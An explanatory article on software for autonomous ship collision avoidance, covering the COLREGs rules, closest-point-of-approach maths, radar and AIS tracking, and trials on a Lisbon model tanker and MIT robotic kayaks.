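# Autonomous ship navigation and collision avoidance: trials on small vessels and the state of practice

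## What collision avoidance requires of a ship's software

In autonomous ship navigation, software steers a vessel, choosing its course and speed without a person at the helm. To avoid collisions, the software has to detect other vessels, estimate where they are heading, judge whether they will come too close, and change course or speed if they will. Engineers call the vessel that carries the software "own ship" and any vessel it must avoid a "target vessel". Researchers have run most of their trials on small boats, known as autonomous surface vehicles (ASVs). For larger vessels, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS).

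Safety is a common argument for autonomous navigation. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues, 2019) cites reports that attribute more than 75% of maritime accidents to human error. That figure is a weak guide to how many accidents automation would prevent, because it leaves out the accidents that crews prevented.

### Head-on, crossing and overtaking

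All ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, which date from 1972 and took effect in July 1977. *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, published by the American ocean and weather agency NOAA, sets out the duties of two vessels that can see each other. These duties begin when there is a risk of collision. Under Rule 7, the risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, because a ship that draws nearer while staying in the same direction will meet the other. A navigator who is in doubt must assume that the risk exists.

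Rule 14 covers head-on encounters, in which two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Neither vessel has priority, and both must turn to starboard (right) so that each passes on the port (left) side of the other.

Under Rule 15, when two vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel. The give-way vessel must keep clear and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead of the other, so it usually turns to starboard and passes behind the stand-on vessel.

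Under Rule 13, a vessel is overtaking when she comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from a ship's side. At night, an observer in that sector would see only the other vessel's white sternlight. The overtaking vessel must give way until she is "finally past and clear", even if the bearing between the two changes so that the encounter looks like a crossing. The software therefore has to store the fact that its ship began by overtaking. If it reclassified the encounter at every radar sweep, it could switch its ship from give-way to stand-on vessel halfway through the manoeuvre.

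The remaining rules govern how to act. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action". Rule 8 adds that a change of course or speed should be large enough for another vessel to notice by eye or radar, and that a series of small changes should be avoided. Ships in these encounters often do not communicate with each other, so the crew on the other bridge must be able to understand what the ship is doing from its turn alone.

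Rule 17 is awkward to program because the stand-on vessel's duty changes as the encounter develops. At first she must hold course and speed. Once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not keeping clear, she may act, but in a crossing she should avoid turning to port for a vessel on her own port side. She must act when the two are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. Software that always stands on will eventually hold its course into a collision, but if it always takes avoiding action instead, it breaks the rule and may turn into the path of a give-way vessel that was about to keep clear.

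### Words without numbers

The action rules do not specify a distance, a time or a size of turn. Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, reads the text from a programmer's point of view and finds no miles or minutes for "early" and no degrees for "substantial". However, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, report that case law puts a readily apparent turn at 35 degrees or more, while common practice often accepts 30. Courts have also repeatedly found stand-on vessels partly at fault, usually for 25%, when they failed to manoeuvre before a collision.

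Where the rules are not specific, designers make different choices, which can reverse what a boat does. For "nearly opposite courses", Eriksen and colleagues describe a margin of 6 degrees either side as common, while Woerner and colleagues set theirs to 13 by default. If a target vessel approaches from 10 degrees off the port bow on an almost opposite course, the 13-degree margin makes this a head-on encounter in which own ship must turn to starboard, while the 6-degree margin makes it a crossing in which own ship must hold her course. Rule 14 requires a vessel in doubt to assume a head-on encounter, which favours the wider margin. Rule 13 also does not specify on which side to overtake. Eriksen and colleagues prefer to pass on the other vessel's port side, to leave her room for a starboard turn. In *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022),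 Meyers, McCord and colleagues programmed their boat to pass on the right and wrongly describe this as a COLREGs requirement.

"Good seamanship" is harder still. Rule 8 requires it by name, and Rule 2 makes crews answerable for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", a phrase that IMO's *COLREG* (2026) keeps. Rule 2 also permits a departure from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A navigator must therefore follow the rules up to some point and then abandon them, and nobody has written down where that point lies. Custom provides some guidance. Small craft generally stay out of the way of large merchant ships even when the small craft have priority under the rules, a habit that Woerner and colleagues cite as the "Law of Gross Tonnage". An officer of a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that the ferry kept clear of everything that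 moved, because it was so quick and manoeuvrable.

Porathe argues against rewriting the COLREGs with numbers, because the text would grow very long and still miss cases, and says the precision belongs in the algorithms. Developers could study recorded traffic in a given area to deduce how early ships there turn and how much room they leave. This seems sensible, but recorded traffic also contains local habits that Porathe describes as sometimes quite contrary to the rules, and a program trained on that traffic would learn those too.

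Rules 11 to 18 apply only between vessels in sight of one another. When vessels in or near restricted visibility cannot see each other, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither has the right to stand on. Software with a good radar may track a ship that no human could see, but it must still determine which rules apply. Porathe points out that own ship may be in clear air while the other is inside a fog bank, and suggests comparing the radar picture with camera images.

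The COLREGs leave so much open to interpretation that the label "COLREGs-compliant" means little unless its user says which rules it covers. Eriksen and colleagues think researchers often misuse the term, and call their own method "COLREGs-aware". Woerner and colleagues found many claims of compliance that didn't state their scope, and devised a numerical score to replace them.

### The closest point of approach

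The easiest judgement to quantify is how close two vessels will come if neither changes course or speed. Navigators call the point where they are nearest each other the closest point of approach (CPA), and describe it by the distance between the vessels at that point (DCPA) and the time left until they reach it (TCPA). *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) treats DCPA as a measure of how severe the situation is and TCPA as a measure of how urgent it is.

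Both follow from the relative position and the relative velocity. Let **p** be the target vessel's position minus own ship's, and **v** the target vessel's velocity minus own ship's. After a time t the separation is |**p** + **v**t|, and its square is

d² = |**p**|² + 2t(**p** · **v**) + t²|**v**|²

This is a parabola in t. Its lowest point lies where the derivative, 2(**p** · **v**) + 2t|**v**|², equals zero, which gives

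TCPA = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²

Putting that time back into the expression for d² gives

DCPA² = |**p**|² − (**p** · **v**)² / |**v**|²

Suppose own ship is heading north at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour). A target vessel 3 nautical miles east and 4 north of her, and so 5 miles off her starboard bow, is heading west at 8 knots. Writing east first and north second, **p** = (3, 4) and **v** = (−8, 0) − (0, 10) = (−8, −10). Then **p** · **v** = −24 − 40 = −64, and |**v**|² = 64 + 100 = 164. The closest approach comes after 64/164 = 0.39 hours, or 23 minutes, at a distance of √(25 − 64²/164) = 0.16 nautical miles, or about 290 metres. Porathe quotes a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters.

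Own ship has the other vessel on her starboard side and must give way. If she immediately turns 35 degrees to starboard and keeps her speed, the same formulas give a passing distance of 1.9 miles, behind the other's stern. Turning only 10 degrees reduces that distance to 0.7 miles, and making the full 35-degree turn 15 minutes later reduces it to 0.8 miles. These figures, which ignore the time the ship needs to turn, show what "early" and "substantial" mean in practice, and a program can calculate them for this one encounter.

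A negative TCPA means the closest approach has passed and the vessels are drawing apart, so a small DCPA alone is not a warning. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* that two circular vessels that do not yet overlap will collide if and only if TCPA is positive and DCPA is no larger than the sum of their radii. The proof assumes that velocities are constant and perfectly known. If the two vessels have exactly the same velocity, the divisor |**v**|² is zero, and the software must use the present distance instead.

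An error of 10 degrees in the target vessel's estimated course can change which vessel passes ahead. In the example, if the target is really steering 10 degrees to the right of the estimated course, she will pass half a mile ahead of own ship, but if she is steering 10 degrees to the left, own ship will pass 0.19 miles ahead of her. Dietrich and colleagues also show that when position and velocity are known only within bounds, computing separate ranges for TCPA and DCPA loses track of which times go with which distances. An alarm that combines the worst value from each range may therefore respond to an encounter that could not happen.

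### From sensors to rudder and engine

The software gets **p** and **v** from its sensors, and the two most common sources fail in different ways. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a vessel's own position, course and speed. Passenger ships and vessels above 300 gross tonnage must carry one. The data arrive ready to use, but Eriksen and colleagues warn that the sender's satellite receiver or the information the crew typed in can be wrong. Many small boats have no transponder, so they do not appear in AIS data.

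Radar detects other vessels without their cooperation by sending out pulses and measuring the direction and delay of the echoes. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which applies to sets installed since July 2008, requires bearings accurate to 1 degree and ranges accurate to 30 metres or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater. At 3 nautical miles, a 1-degree error shifts an object's measured position sideways by nearly 100 metres. The set must show two small objects as separate if they are 40 metres apart in range or 2.5 degrees apart in bearing; closer objects may appear as one. Rain and waves also produce echoes, which make other objects harder to detect. The standard allows for this and requires only that the manual state how much detection is reduced.

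A conventional radar echo also gives a vessel's position but not its velocity. Meyers and colleagues used a radar that turned once every 2.5 seconds, and a vessel at 10 knots moves 13 metres in that time. If even part of a 100-metre position error varies from one sweep to the next, a course calculated from two successive positions is useless. The software therefore has to combine many sweeps into a track, which is a running estimate of the target vessel's position, course and speed. Errors in such tracks were the main difficulty in the Norwegian speedboat trials of Eriksen and colleagues.

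Meyers and colleagues ran the whole chain of steps on the Jetyak, a small motorised boat, on the Charles River in Boston. The software first lays each radar sweep over a chart and discards echoes that touch land. It also removes a ring of false returns in the radar's dead zone, close to the antenna. Each remaining patch on the water is a possible vessel.

A Kalman filter then turns the patches into tracks. It predicts each known vessel's next position assuming constant velocity, compares the prediction with the new echo, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. When there are several vessels, the software must also decide which echo belongs to which track. It searches within an ellipse around each predicted position and picks the most probable overall matching, ruling out any jump of more than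 25 metres between sweeps, since no boat on that river was likely to exceed 10 metres per second. If a vessel vanishes for a sweep, often because its echo has merged with the shore, the filter continues the track by prediction alone. Because the filter averages predictions with measurements, a track may take several sweeps to follow a vessel's turn.

The software then assesses the risk of collision, which many systems do by comparing DCPA and TCPA with thresholds. In the reinforcement-learning work of 2021, risk falls smoothly with distance, from its maximum inside a minimum safe distance to zero beyond an outer one. The Jetyak used a cruder test that applied the rules only to vessels ahead of it and chose the type of encounter from the difference between the two headings. Rule 14 refers to the lights and aspect that an observer sees, which show where the bow points, while radar tracks show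 movement over the ground. Woerner and colleagues note that in a strong current the two directions can differ enough for software to apply the wrong rule.

The guidance layer decides what the ship should do. The Jetyak's guidance marked a forbidden area beside each target vessel, placed so that any path around it would obey the rules as the program implemented them, and searched for a short route through the remaining water. Other systems use model predictive control (MPC). They simulate several possible manoeuvres over a time horizon, score each for risk, delay and rule-breaking, and choose the one with the best score. They carry out only the first part of that manoeuvre before repeating the process with fresh data.

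The result is a desired course and speed, or a list of waypoints, which goes to the autopilot. The autopilot works out the rudder angle and engine power needed, measures how the vessel actually moves and corrects the difference. Eriksen and colleagues stress that poor control at this level limits how well all the software levels above it can perform. Their boat, the 8.45-metre Telemetron, has a single steerable outboard engine, so it cannot push itself directly sideways. It can reach 18 metres per second, where it skims over the water, but the standard equations of ship motion hold for this boat only up to about 3.5 metres per second. A guidance program that relied on those equations would plan turns that the boat could not follow accurately.

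### Long and short horizons

Avoiding a ship that is half an hour away is a different problem from avoiding one that has just turned towards own ship. Long-horizon methods use charts, all known traffic and the COLREGs to search for a good route. This takes time, and the route is only as good as the forecast of what other vessels will do. Short-horizon methods use less information to plan a little way ahead, and can respond quickly. But they tend to get stuck, because choosing the step that looks best each time can leave the boat between a target vessel and a shoal.

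Eriksen and colleagues therefore propose three layers. The top layer plans a route from start to destination and may ignore moving vessels. The middle layer adjusts the route to avoid traffic under the COLREGs. The bottom layer handles vessels that manoeuvre suddenly or that the sensors detect late, and ensures that own ship's manoeuvres are physically feasible. It also serves as a backup if the middle layer finds no solution in time. A trial of one layer is little evidence of how well the others work, because a boat that avoids collisions well at close range may have got that close only because no higher layer planned ahead.

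### Kinds of test, from computer to open traffic

In pure simulation, equations move own ship and the target vessels, so testers can run the software through thousands of encounters at little cost. The simulation omits whatever its programmer did not model, which commonly includes errors in the tracks, delays in the computer and the autopilot, gusts and currents, and target vessels that depart from a script.

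A bridge simulator is a mock-up of a ship's bridge, with working controls and displays, used to train officers. Connecting the software to it exposes faults in the interfaces between systems, and experienced navigators can judge the manoeuvres or steer the other ships. The sea, the hull and the radar echoes are still simulated, and the participants know that a collision will hurt nobody.

The next step tests own ship on real water against a virtual target, a vessel that exists only in software. Wind, waves, engine and steering are now real, and the team can stage a near-collision repeatedly without danger. The test does not cover detection, because the guidance receives the target's position directly from the program that simulates it. Unless the team adds artificial errors, the guidance has better information than any sensor would supply.

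An instrumented target vessel is a second boat carrying a satellite receiver. Engineers can check the track from own ship's radar against the true position recorded in the target's log. Sometimes the target transmits its position to own ship, in which case the trial doesn't test detection, just as a trial with a virtual target doesn't. The target's crew normally follow an agreed course and know what own ship is supposed to do, so the encounter involves no surprise. Trials tend to have few runs because each run needs two boats, two crews and suitable weather.

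Uncontrolled traffic consists of vessels whose crews are not part of the experiment. The Jetyak met such boats at close range during a mission of 3.4 nautical miles. These encounters test the sensors on whatever traffic is present, but the team cannot repeat them and seldom knows the other vessels' true positions. Dangerous situations are also rare, and when one ends safely, it can be hard to tell whether the software or the other boat's skipper prevented the collision.

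The order is rough, because a bridge simulator with an officer steering the target vessel can test how people react to the software, which a virtual target on real water cannot. For any trial afloat, it also matters whether the loop was closed, meaning the software's decisions steered the vessel. If the system only logged its advice while a person steered, a bad recommendation had no consequences, and the next recommendation started from a position the person had chosen.

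## A model tanker on a Lisbon lake

In the early 2010s, researchers at the University of Lisbon tested collision-avoidance software on a free-running model ship. *Experimental Evaluations on Ship Autonomous Navigation and Collision Avoidance by Intelligent Guidance* (Perera, Ferrari and colleagues, 2015) describes trials on a lake in which the software steered a 2.59-metre model of the chemical tanker *Aurora*, while a computer simulated the vessel the model had to avoid. *Experimental Results on Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ship Manoeuvres* (2013), by the same five authors, reported a first set of these experiments.

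The group had already run a model without a person steering. Moreira and Guedes Soares (2011), in *Autonomous Ship Model to Perform Manoeuvring Tests*, put a computer, a satellite receiver, inertial sensors and a wind gauge aboard a model of another tanker, the *Esso Osaka*. The computer communicated by radio with a second one on shore, where an operator could abort a mission or override the automatic rudder and speed commands. The first version of the software, written in LabVIEW, communicated too slowly to control the model, so the team moved to MATLAB. The model followed waypoints and carried out standard manoeuvres in water free of obstacles. Perera and colleagues added a way to decide what to do when another vessel is in the way.

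### Three systems in one loop

Their software has three systems. The traffic monitoring system estimates the target vessel's position and motion. The collision avoidance system chooses a change of course or speed, and the vessel control system makes that change using the rudder and propeller. The cycle then repeats from the model's new position.

The monitoring system uses an extended Kalman filter. The ordinary Kalman filter, like the one on the Jetyak, suits a vessel that keeps a constant velocity, because its next position is a linear function of its present position and velocity. A turning vessel is harder to predict. At speed V and course χ, measured clockwise from north, it moves V sin χ metres east and V cos χ metres north each second, and neither is a linear function of χ. At every step the extended filter replaces these curves with their tangents at the current estimate, then predicts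 and corrects as the ordinary filter does.

The tangent approximates the curve well only near the point where they touch. If the estimated course is wrong by 5 degrees, the approximation error in the eastward speed is at most 0.4% of V, but at 40 degrees it can reach 24%. An extended filter that starts with a poor guess of a vessel's course may therefore recover slowly or not at all.

Moreira and Guedes Soares used the same kind of filter to estimate their own model's position, heading and speed, including when a sensor failed. With a virtual target, any error in the distance between the two vessels comes from own ship's sensors.

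### Fuzzy rules for a crossing

The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes fuzzy logic as one way to program the vague terms in the COLREGs. In fuzzy logic, the statement "the target vessel is close" can be partly true, with a value such as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas ordinary logic allows only true or false.

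Perera, Carvalho and Guedes Soares (2011), in *Fuzzy logic based decision making system for collision avoidance of ocean navigation*, built such a decision stage and tested it in simulation. Its four inputs are the range to the target vessel, the ratio of the target's speed to own ship's, its bearing from own ship, and its course relative to own ship's. The program sorts each input into overlapping categories and applies a table of if-then rules. It combines the rules by Ebrahim Mamdani's method, in which each rule's conclusion is also a fuzzy category, such as "moderate turn to starboard".

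In the crossing from the previous section, for example, own ship is heading north at 10 knots, and the target vessel, 5 nautical miles off the starboard bow, is heading west at 8 knots. The categories, degrees and rules below are illustrative and simpler than those in the Lisbon software.

| Input | Value | Degree of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5 nautical miles | "medium" 0.75, "close" 0.25 |
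| Speed ratio | 0.8 | "similar" 0.6, "slower" 0.4 |
| Bearing | 37° to starboard | "starboard bow" 1 |
| Relative course | 90° to port | "crossing to port" 1 |

Suppose one rule prescribes a moderate turn to starboard if the range is medium, the speed similar, the bearing on the starboard bow and the relative course crossing to port. All four conditions must hold, so the rule's strength is that of its weakest condition, min(0.75, 0.6, 1, 1) = 0.6. A second rule prescribes the same turn for a slower target vessel and has a strength of 0.4. When two rules prescribe the same turn, the stronger one counts, so "moderate turn" gets 0.6. Two similar rules for a close target vessel prescribe a large turn, each with a strength of 0.25.

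The rudder needs a single number. Let "moderate turn" be a triangle that rises from 0 at 10 degrees to 1 at 30 degrees and falls back to 0 at 50. Let "large turn" be the same triangle moved 20 degrees to the right, with its peak at 50. The program cuts the first triangle off at a height of 0.6 and the second at 0.25, and lays one over the other. It then finds the centre of gravity of the combined shape, whose height at a turn of x degrees is μ(x):

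x* = ∫ x μ(x) dx / ∫ μ(x) dx

These two triangles give a turn of 36 degrees to starboard. If own ship turns at once and keeps its speed, it will pass just under 2 miles from the target vessel.

The answer changes gradually as the range decreases. At 4 miles the target vessel is equally "medium" and "close", at 0.5 each, and the centre of gravity moves to 40 degrees. With a sharp boundary between the two categories, the answer would jump from 30 degrees to 50 as the target vessel crossed it, and noise in the measured range could make the answer jump back and forth.

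Averaging also works poorly where the COLREGs require a choice. For example, the approach of a target vessel on a nearly opposite course, slightly to port, may count as head-on or as a crossing. If the rules for "turn 30 degrees" and "hold course" are equally strong, and their triangles have the same width, the centre of gravity lies at 15 degrees. That is less than half of what courts regard as a readily apparent turn, so the compromise satisfies neither rule. Equally strong rules for turns to port and to starboard would cancel out and send own ship straight ahead. A designer has to write the table so that conflicting rules never apply together with similar strength, or add a step that picks one.

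The table also grows quickly. Three categories each for range and speed ratio and eight each for bearing and relative course give 3 × 3 × 8 × 8 = 576 combinations, and somebody has to decide what own ship should do in each. But an engineer who disagrees with a manoeuvre can look up the rules that produced it. The 2025 review describes this transparency as a strength of fuzzy methods, since a remote operator can understand an output such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust".

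The rules take range as an input, so they can also handle the changing duty of a stand-on vessel. In the 2011 simulations, own ship was the stand-on vessel but took avoiding action when the target vessel failed to give way as required.

### From parallel decisions to a sequence

When there are several target vessels, the fuzzy stage produces a separate decision for each at once. One decision may be to turn to starboard and another to slow down. Own ship has one rudder and one propeller, so the software has to decide what to do first.

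Perera and colleagues used a Bayesian network to work out the order in which own ship should change course and speed. A Bayesian network is a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, so new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. This network estimates how urgent each decision is, mainly from the estimated time left before each possible collision.

The arithmetic of a single link is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives a 30% probability that a certain encounter needs action within two minutes. The estimated time to collision then falls below ten minutes, which happens in 80% of urgent encounters and 20% of the rest. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

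(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

The encounter moves up the queue. If the estimate was a noisy reading, the next few readings will lower the probability again, whereas a fixed threshold would have triggered the manoeuvre at once.

The network's main purpose was to put decisions about different vessels in order, but the lake trials never required this because each encounter involved only own ship and one target vessel. The network could still decide when to act and whether to change course or speed first.

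### What happens at a scale of 1 to 66

The model's scale follows from her speed. The waves that a hull makes as it moves account for much of its resistance, and a model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship if both have the same Froude number,

Fr = V / √(gL)

where V is speed, L is length and g is the acceleration of gravity. A speed of 0.983 metres per second for the model represents 15.5 knots, or 7.97 metres per second, for the ship. The ship is therefore 8.11 times as fast. Since g is the same for both, the ratio of the lengths must be the square of the ratio of the speeds, which gives 8.11² = 65.8. Pedro, Pinheiro and colleagues, in *Modelação física e numérica da interação hidrodinâmica entre dois navios*, a study of the wake that this model makes as she passes a moored ship, put the scale at 1:65.7. At that scale the model stands for a ship 170 metres long and 28 metres wide.

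Time is distance divided by speed, so it shrinks by a factor of 65.7/8.1, which is again 8.1. On the lake, the crossing above would begin 141 metres away, and the closest approach would come after just under 3 minutes instead of 23. The 2-mile passing distance that the Nautical Institute suggests for the open sea would shrink to 56 metres.

Delays and measurement errors do not shrink with the model. A one-second delay in the computer and radio link corresponds to eight seconds on the full-size ship, and a 1-metre error in satellite position corresponds to 66 metres. In these respects the software had a harder task on the lake than it would have on a real tanker with the same equipment.

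Natural wind is a bigger problem. For a proper scale test, wind speed should fall by the same factor of 8.1 as the ship's speed, so a light breeze of 2 metres per second on the lake affects the model as a near-gale of 16 metres per second affects the ship. A breeze of 5 metres per second is equivalent to 40, which is hurricane force. Wind force grows with the area the wind blows on, while weight grows with volume, so the same wind pushes the model 66 times as hard, relative to her weight, as it pushes the ship. During the runs of Pedro and colleagues, the model weighed 84 kilograms with her load and equipment, equivalent to about 24,000 tonnes at full scale.

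Waves scale with length, so ripples 5 centimetres high correspond to waves of 3.3 metres. The viscosity of water does not scale, so friction makes up a larger share of the model's resistance than of the ship's. The model's propeller therefore has to work relatively harder, which changes the flow over the rudder behind it. A control system tuned on the model would need retuning on the ship.

Sideways drift also affects which rule applies. If the wind pushes the model sideways at 0.2 metres per second while it moves ahead at 0.98, it travels 11.5 degrees away from where its bow points, nearly twice the common 6-degree margin for a head-on encounter.

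### Staging a collision course in the wind

Wind on the lake pushed the model around, which made encounters hard to arrange. Tests usually start both vessels at chosen points and times so that they will collide if neither acts. With a model only 2.59 metres long, a few metres of drift can make the vessels miss each other anyway, leaving the software no collision to avoid.

Perera and colleagues therefore gave the virtual target an extra routine that sought out a collision course. The geometry is the navigator's rule of constant bearing. Two vessels that are drawing closer will collide if they move equally fast across the line that joins them, which means

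V_t sin α_t = V_o sin α_o

where each α is the angle between a vessel's course and that line, and the subscripts stand for target and own ship. In the illustrative crossing, the target vessel would need to steer about 4.5 degrees further to port to hit own ship. If the wind changes own ship's speed or direction of travel, the right-hand side of the equation changes too, and the target vessel needs a new course.

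This makes the encounter less natural, because the target vessel kept adjusting her course. If the routine that adjusted it kept running after own ship began to turn, the target vessel was in effect pursuing own ship and would have been harder to avoid than ordinary traffic. If the routine stopped at that point, own ship had to avoid a vessel on a steady course.

The virtual target took no avoiding action, so any safe passing was due to the model's manoeuvre. But this setup leaves out the danger that a give-way vessel turns late, just as own ship has decided to take avoiding action itself, and the two manoeuvres cancel out.

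The trials also could not show whether the software manoeuvres unnecessarily. *A Simple Problem of Ship Collision Avoidance*, a later article from UiT The Arctic University of Norway that cites Perera's work, warns that without a proper estimate of collision risk, vessels may take avoiding action when none is needed. It calls the validity of studies that lack such an estimate "somewhat questionable". A ship that swerves for harmless traffic endangers nearby vessels. Detecting this fault requires encounters in which the right decision is to carry on, and a target vessel designed to seek out collisions does not provide them.

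The model's avoidance system was also scaled down from the one designed for ships. Perera and colleagues report successful results in "several collision avoidance situations". These results show that the decision and control stages could run in real time on a physical hull, and that the model could carry out the chosen manoeuvres in wind that was very strong for its size. The 2011 simulations could not show this, but the reported successes are still not enough to estimate how often the system would fail. Even ten successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of one in four.

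### Later tests with the same model

Pedro and colleagues ran the model in a straight line across an indoor tank, past a row of wave probes, and their results give an idea of how precisely she could be steered. Every run started 0.57 metres from the line of probes. In the ten deep-water runs they list, she passed the probes at distances of 0.61 to 1.56 metres, and they write that the control system could not yet repeat the same passing distance. Her speed, about 0.8 metres per second, had usually not settled either.

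The largest deviation, almost exactly 1 metre, corresponds to 65 metres for the full-size ship. That hardly matters in the open sea, where vessels are a mile or two apart, but in a harbour channel it could put the ship aground or into the oncoming lane. These runs took place indoors, so wind did not cause the deviation.

Xu, Hinostroza and Guedes Soares (2021), in *Modified Vector Field Path-Following Control System for an Underactuated Autonomous Surface Ship*, first measured how the model responds to its rudder. They used zigzag tests, in which the rudder is turned 20 degrees to one side until the heading has changed by 20 degrees, and then 20 degrees to the other. They fitted a simple steering equation to one test, and it predicted a second test well. The time constant was 7.75 seconds, which is roughly how long the model takes to reach two-thirds of its final rate of turn. At 0.98 metres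 per second, it covers almost 8 metres in that time, or three times its length. The same delay on the full-size ship would last about a minute.

They also replaced the fuzzy rules and the Bayesian network with a vector field, which assigns a desired heading to every point on the water. Far from the planned path, the headings point steeply towards it, and closer in they gradually turn parallel to it. An obstacle adds a second set of headings that point away from it, and the autopilot steers by the sum of the two.

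In its simplest form, this method pushes a ship away from an obstacle even when she has already passed it or was never going to hit it. Xu and colleagues therefore switched on the repelling part only when the ship's current velocity would take her into a safety zone around the obstacle. In their simulations, this shortened the route. Without the switch, the ship swung from side to side as the pull toward the path and the push from the obstacle alternated. The switch checks for a risk of collision before the ship reacts, which meets the requirement in the UiT article.

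The trial on water took place in a swimming pool 50 metres long and 20 wide. The obstacle, a circle 6 metres across in the middle of the pool, existed only in the software. The model set off from one corner towards the opposite corner with its propeller at constant speed, and steered round the circle. Xu and colleagues had enlarged the repelling zone for safety, because the effects of wind and waves are large for a model of this size.

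This was a better test of steering than the lake trials, since the team had measured the model's response beforehand and designed the autopilot around it. It was an easier test of collision avoidance because the obstacle stayed still in a known position, so there was nothing to detect or predict, and the COLREGs' rules on giving way did not apply. The pool had room for only one obstacle. Xu and colleagues leave larger areas, moving obstacles, wind and waves to later model tests.

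## Autonomous kayaks at MIT and a score for following the rules

The fuzzy rules for the Lisbon model averaged several turns into one, and the vector field that replaced them added up headings. Either method can produce a course that suits none of the aims behind it. Several years earlier, a group based partly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had tested an alternative on two robotic kayaks. *A Method for Protocol-Based Collision Avoidance between Autonomous Marine Surface Craft* (Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues, 2006) describes how the software weighed the COLREGS against the boat's own route, and reports encounters in which it steered one kayak clear of the other. In a later MIT thesis, *COLREGS-Compliant Autonomous Collision Avoidance Using Multi-Objective Optimization with Interval Programming*, Woerner (2014) believes these were the first on-water trials of autonomous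 collision avoidance under the COLREGS.

### Why the average of two headings can be the worst choice

The kayaks' software consists of independent modules called behaviours, each with one aim, such as reaching the next waypoint or obeying Rule 14. When behaviours require different courses, the software has to resolve the conflict. The simplest way is to let the most important behaviour take over completely, but a boat that ignores its route whenever another vessel is near can waste a lot of time. Many robots instead steer the average of the behaviours' preferred headings.

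Averaging works when the headings in between are nearly as good for both behaviours, but opposite turns cancel out, as they can in the fuzzy rules. If another vessel is coming straight at own ship, the best heading may be 30 degrees to starboard for the head-on behaviour and 30 degrees to port, towards the next waypoint, for the waypoint behaviour. The average of the two is straight ahead.

In the kayaks' software, each behaviour gives a score to every possible heading. The software adds up the scores and picks the heading with the highest total. With invented scores, the encounter might look like this:

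| Heading | Head-on behaviour | Waypoint behaviour | Sum | Sum if the waypoint counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° to port | 40 | 70 | 110 | 180 |
| 30° to port | 20 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 30° to starboard | 100 | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| 60° to starboard | 90 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

With equal weights, the total is highest for a turn of 30 degrees to starboard and lowest for straight ahead. If the waypoint behaviour's weight is doubled, own ship turns 30 degrees to port and breaks Rule 14. In a weighted sum, a rule is only a strong preference, and a badly chosen weight lets the waypoint behaviour override it.

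### Interval programming

The real software chooses three things at once: the heading θ, the speed v and the time-on-leg t, which is how long the boat intends to keep that heading and speed. Each behaviour i supplies a function f_i with a positive weight w_i, and the helm, the module that makes the decision, finds the values that maximise

w₁f₁(θ, v, t) + w₂f₂(θ, v, t) + … + w_k f_k(θ, v, t)

The basic collision avoidance function depends on the closest point of approach during the leg. In one example, Benjamin and colleagues treat a passing distance below 10 metres as a collision and give full marks above 75 metres, with the score rising linearly in between. The time-on-leg matters because the calculation stops when the leg ends. If own ship heads at 4 metres per second towards a vessel 200 metres away that is approaching at 3 metres per second, a 20-second leg ends with the two 60 metres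 apart and scores 77 out of 100. A 30-second leg on the same heading ends in a collision and scores zero. A short leg can therefore make a collision course look safe, but the helm isn't committed to the whole leg because it makes a new decision four times a second.

The head-on behaviour uses the same distance but raises the scores of turns to starboard and lowers those of turns to port. The crossing behaviour lowers the score of any leg that would pass ahead of the other vessel. Weights can change as the encounter develops. For example, the weight of the basic avoidance behaviour depends on how close the vessels would come if own ship carried on for a set number of seconds.

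Checking every combination would be slow. With steps of 1 degree, 0.1 metres per second and 1 second, a boat with a top speed of 4 metres per second and legs of up to a minute has nearly 900,000 options, and the helm has a quarter of a second to compare them. Interval programming avoids this by approximating each function with flat or sloping pieces, typically about 600 for the waypoint function. The solver searches through combinations of pieces and discards any group whose best possible total is lower than one it has already found. It starts from the previous decision, which is usually still a good one. When something changes suddenly, such as the other vessel's course, the search takes roughly 50% longer, but a 600-megahertz computer could still finish it in time.

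The solver always finds the highest total for the approximated functions. Any error comes from the approximation, so using too few pieces may miss a narrow gap between two vessels. The method is still in use. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) describes a group of uncrewed boats that solve the same kind of problem four times a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

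### Two kayaks, one of them avoiding

In a simulated encounter, Benjamin and colleagues gave one vehicle only the waypoint and basic avoidance behaviours. It avoided the other vehicle but passed it on the wrong side under the COLREGS, so following the rules required separate behaviours.

On the water, each kayak carried a compass and a satellite receiver that updated once a second. The kayaks sent each other their position, heading and speed over Wi-Fi four times a second.

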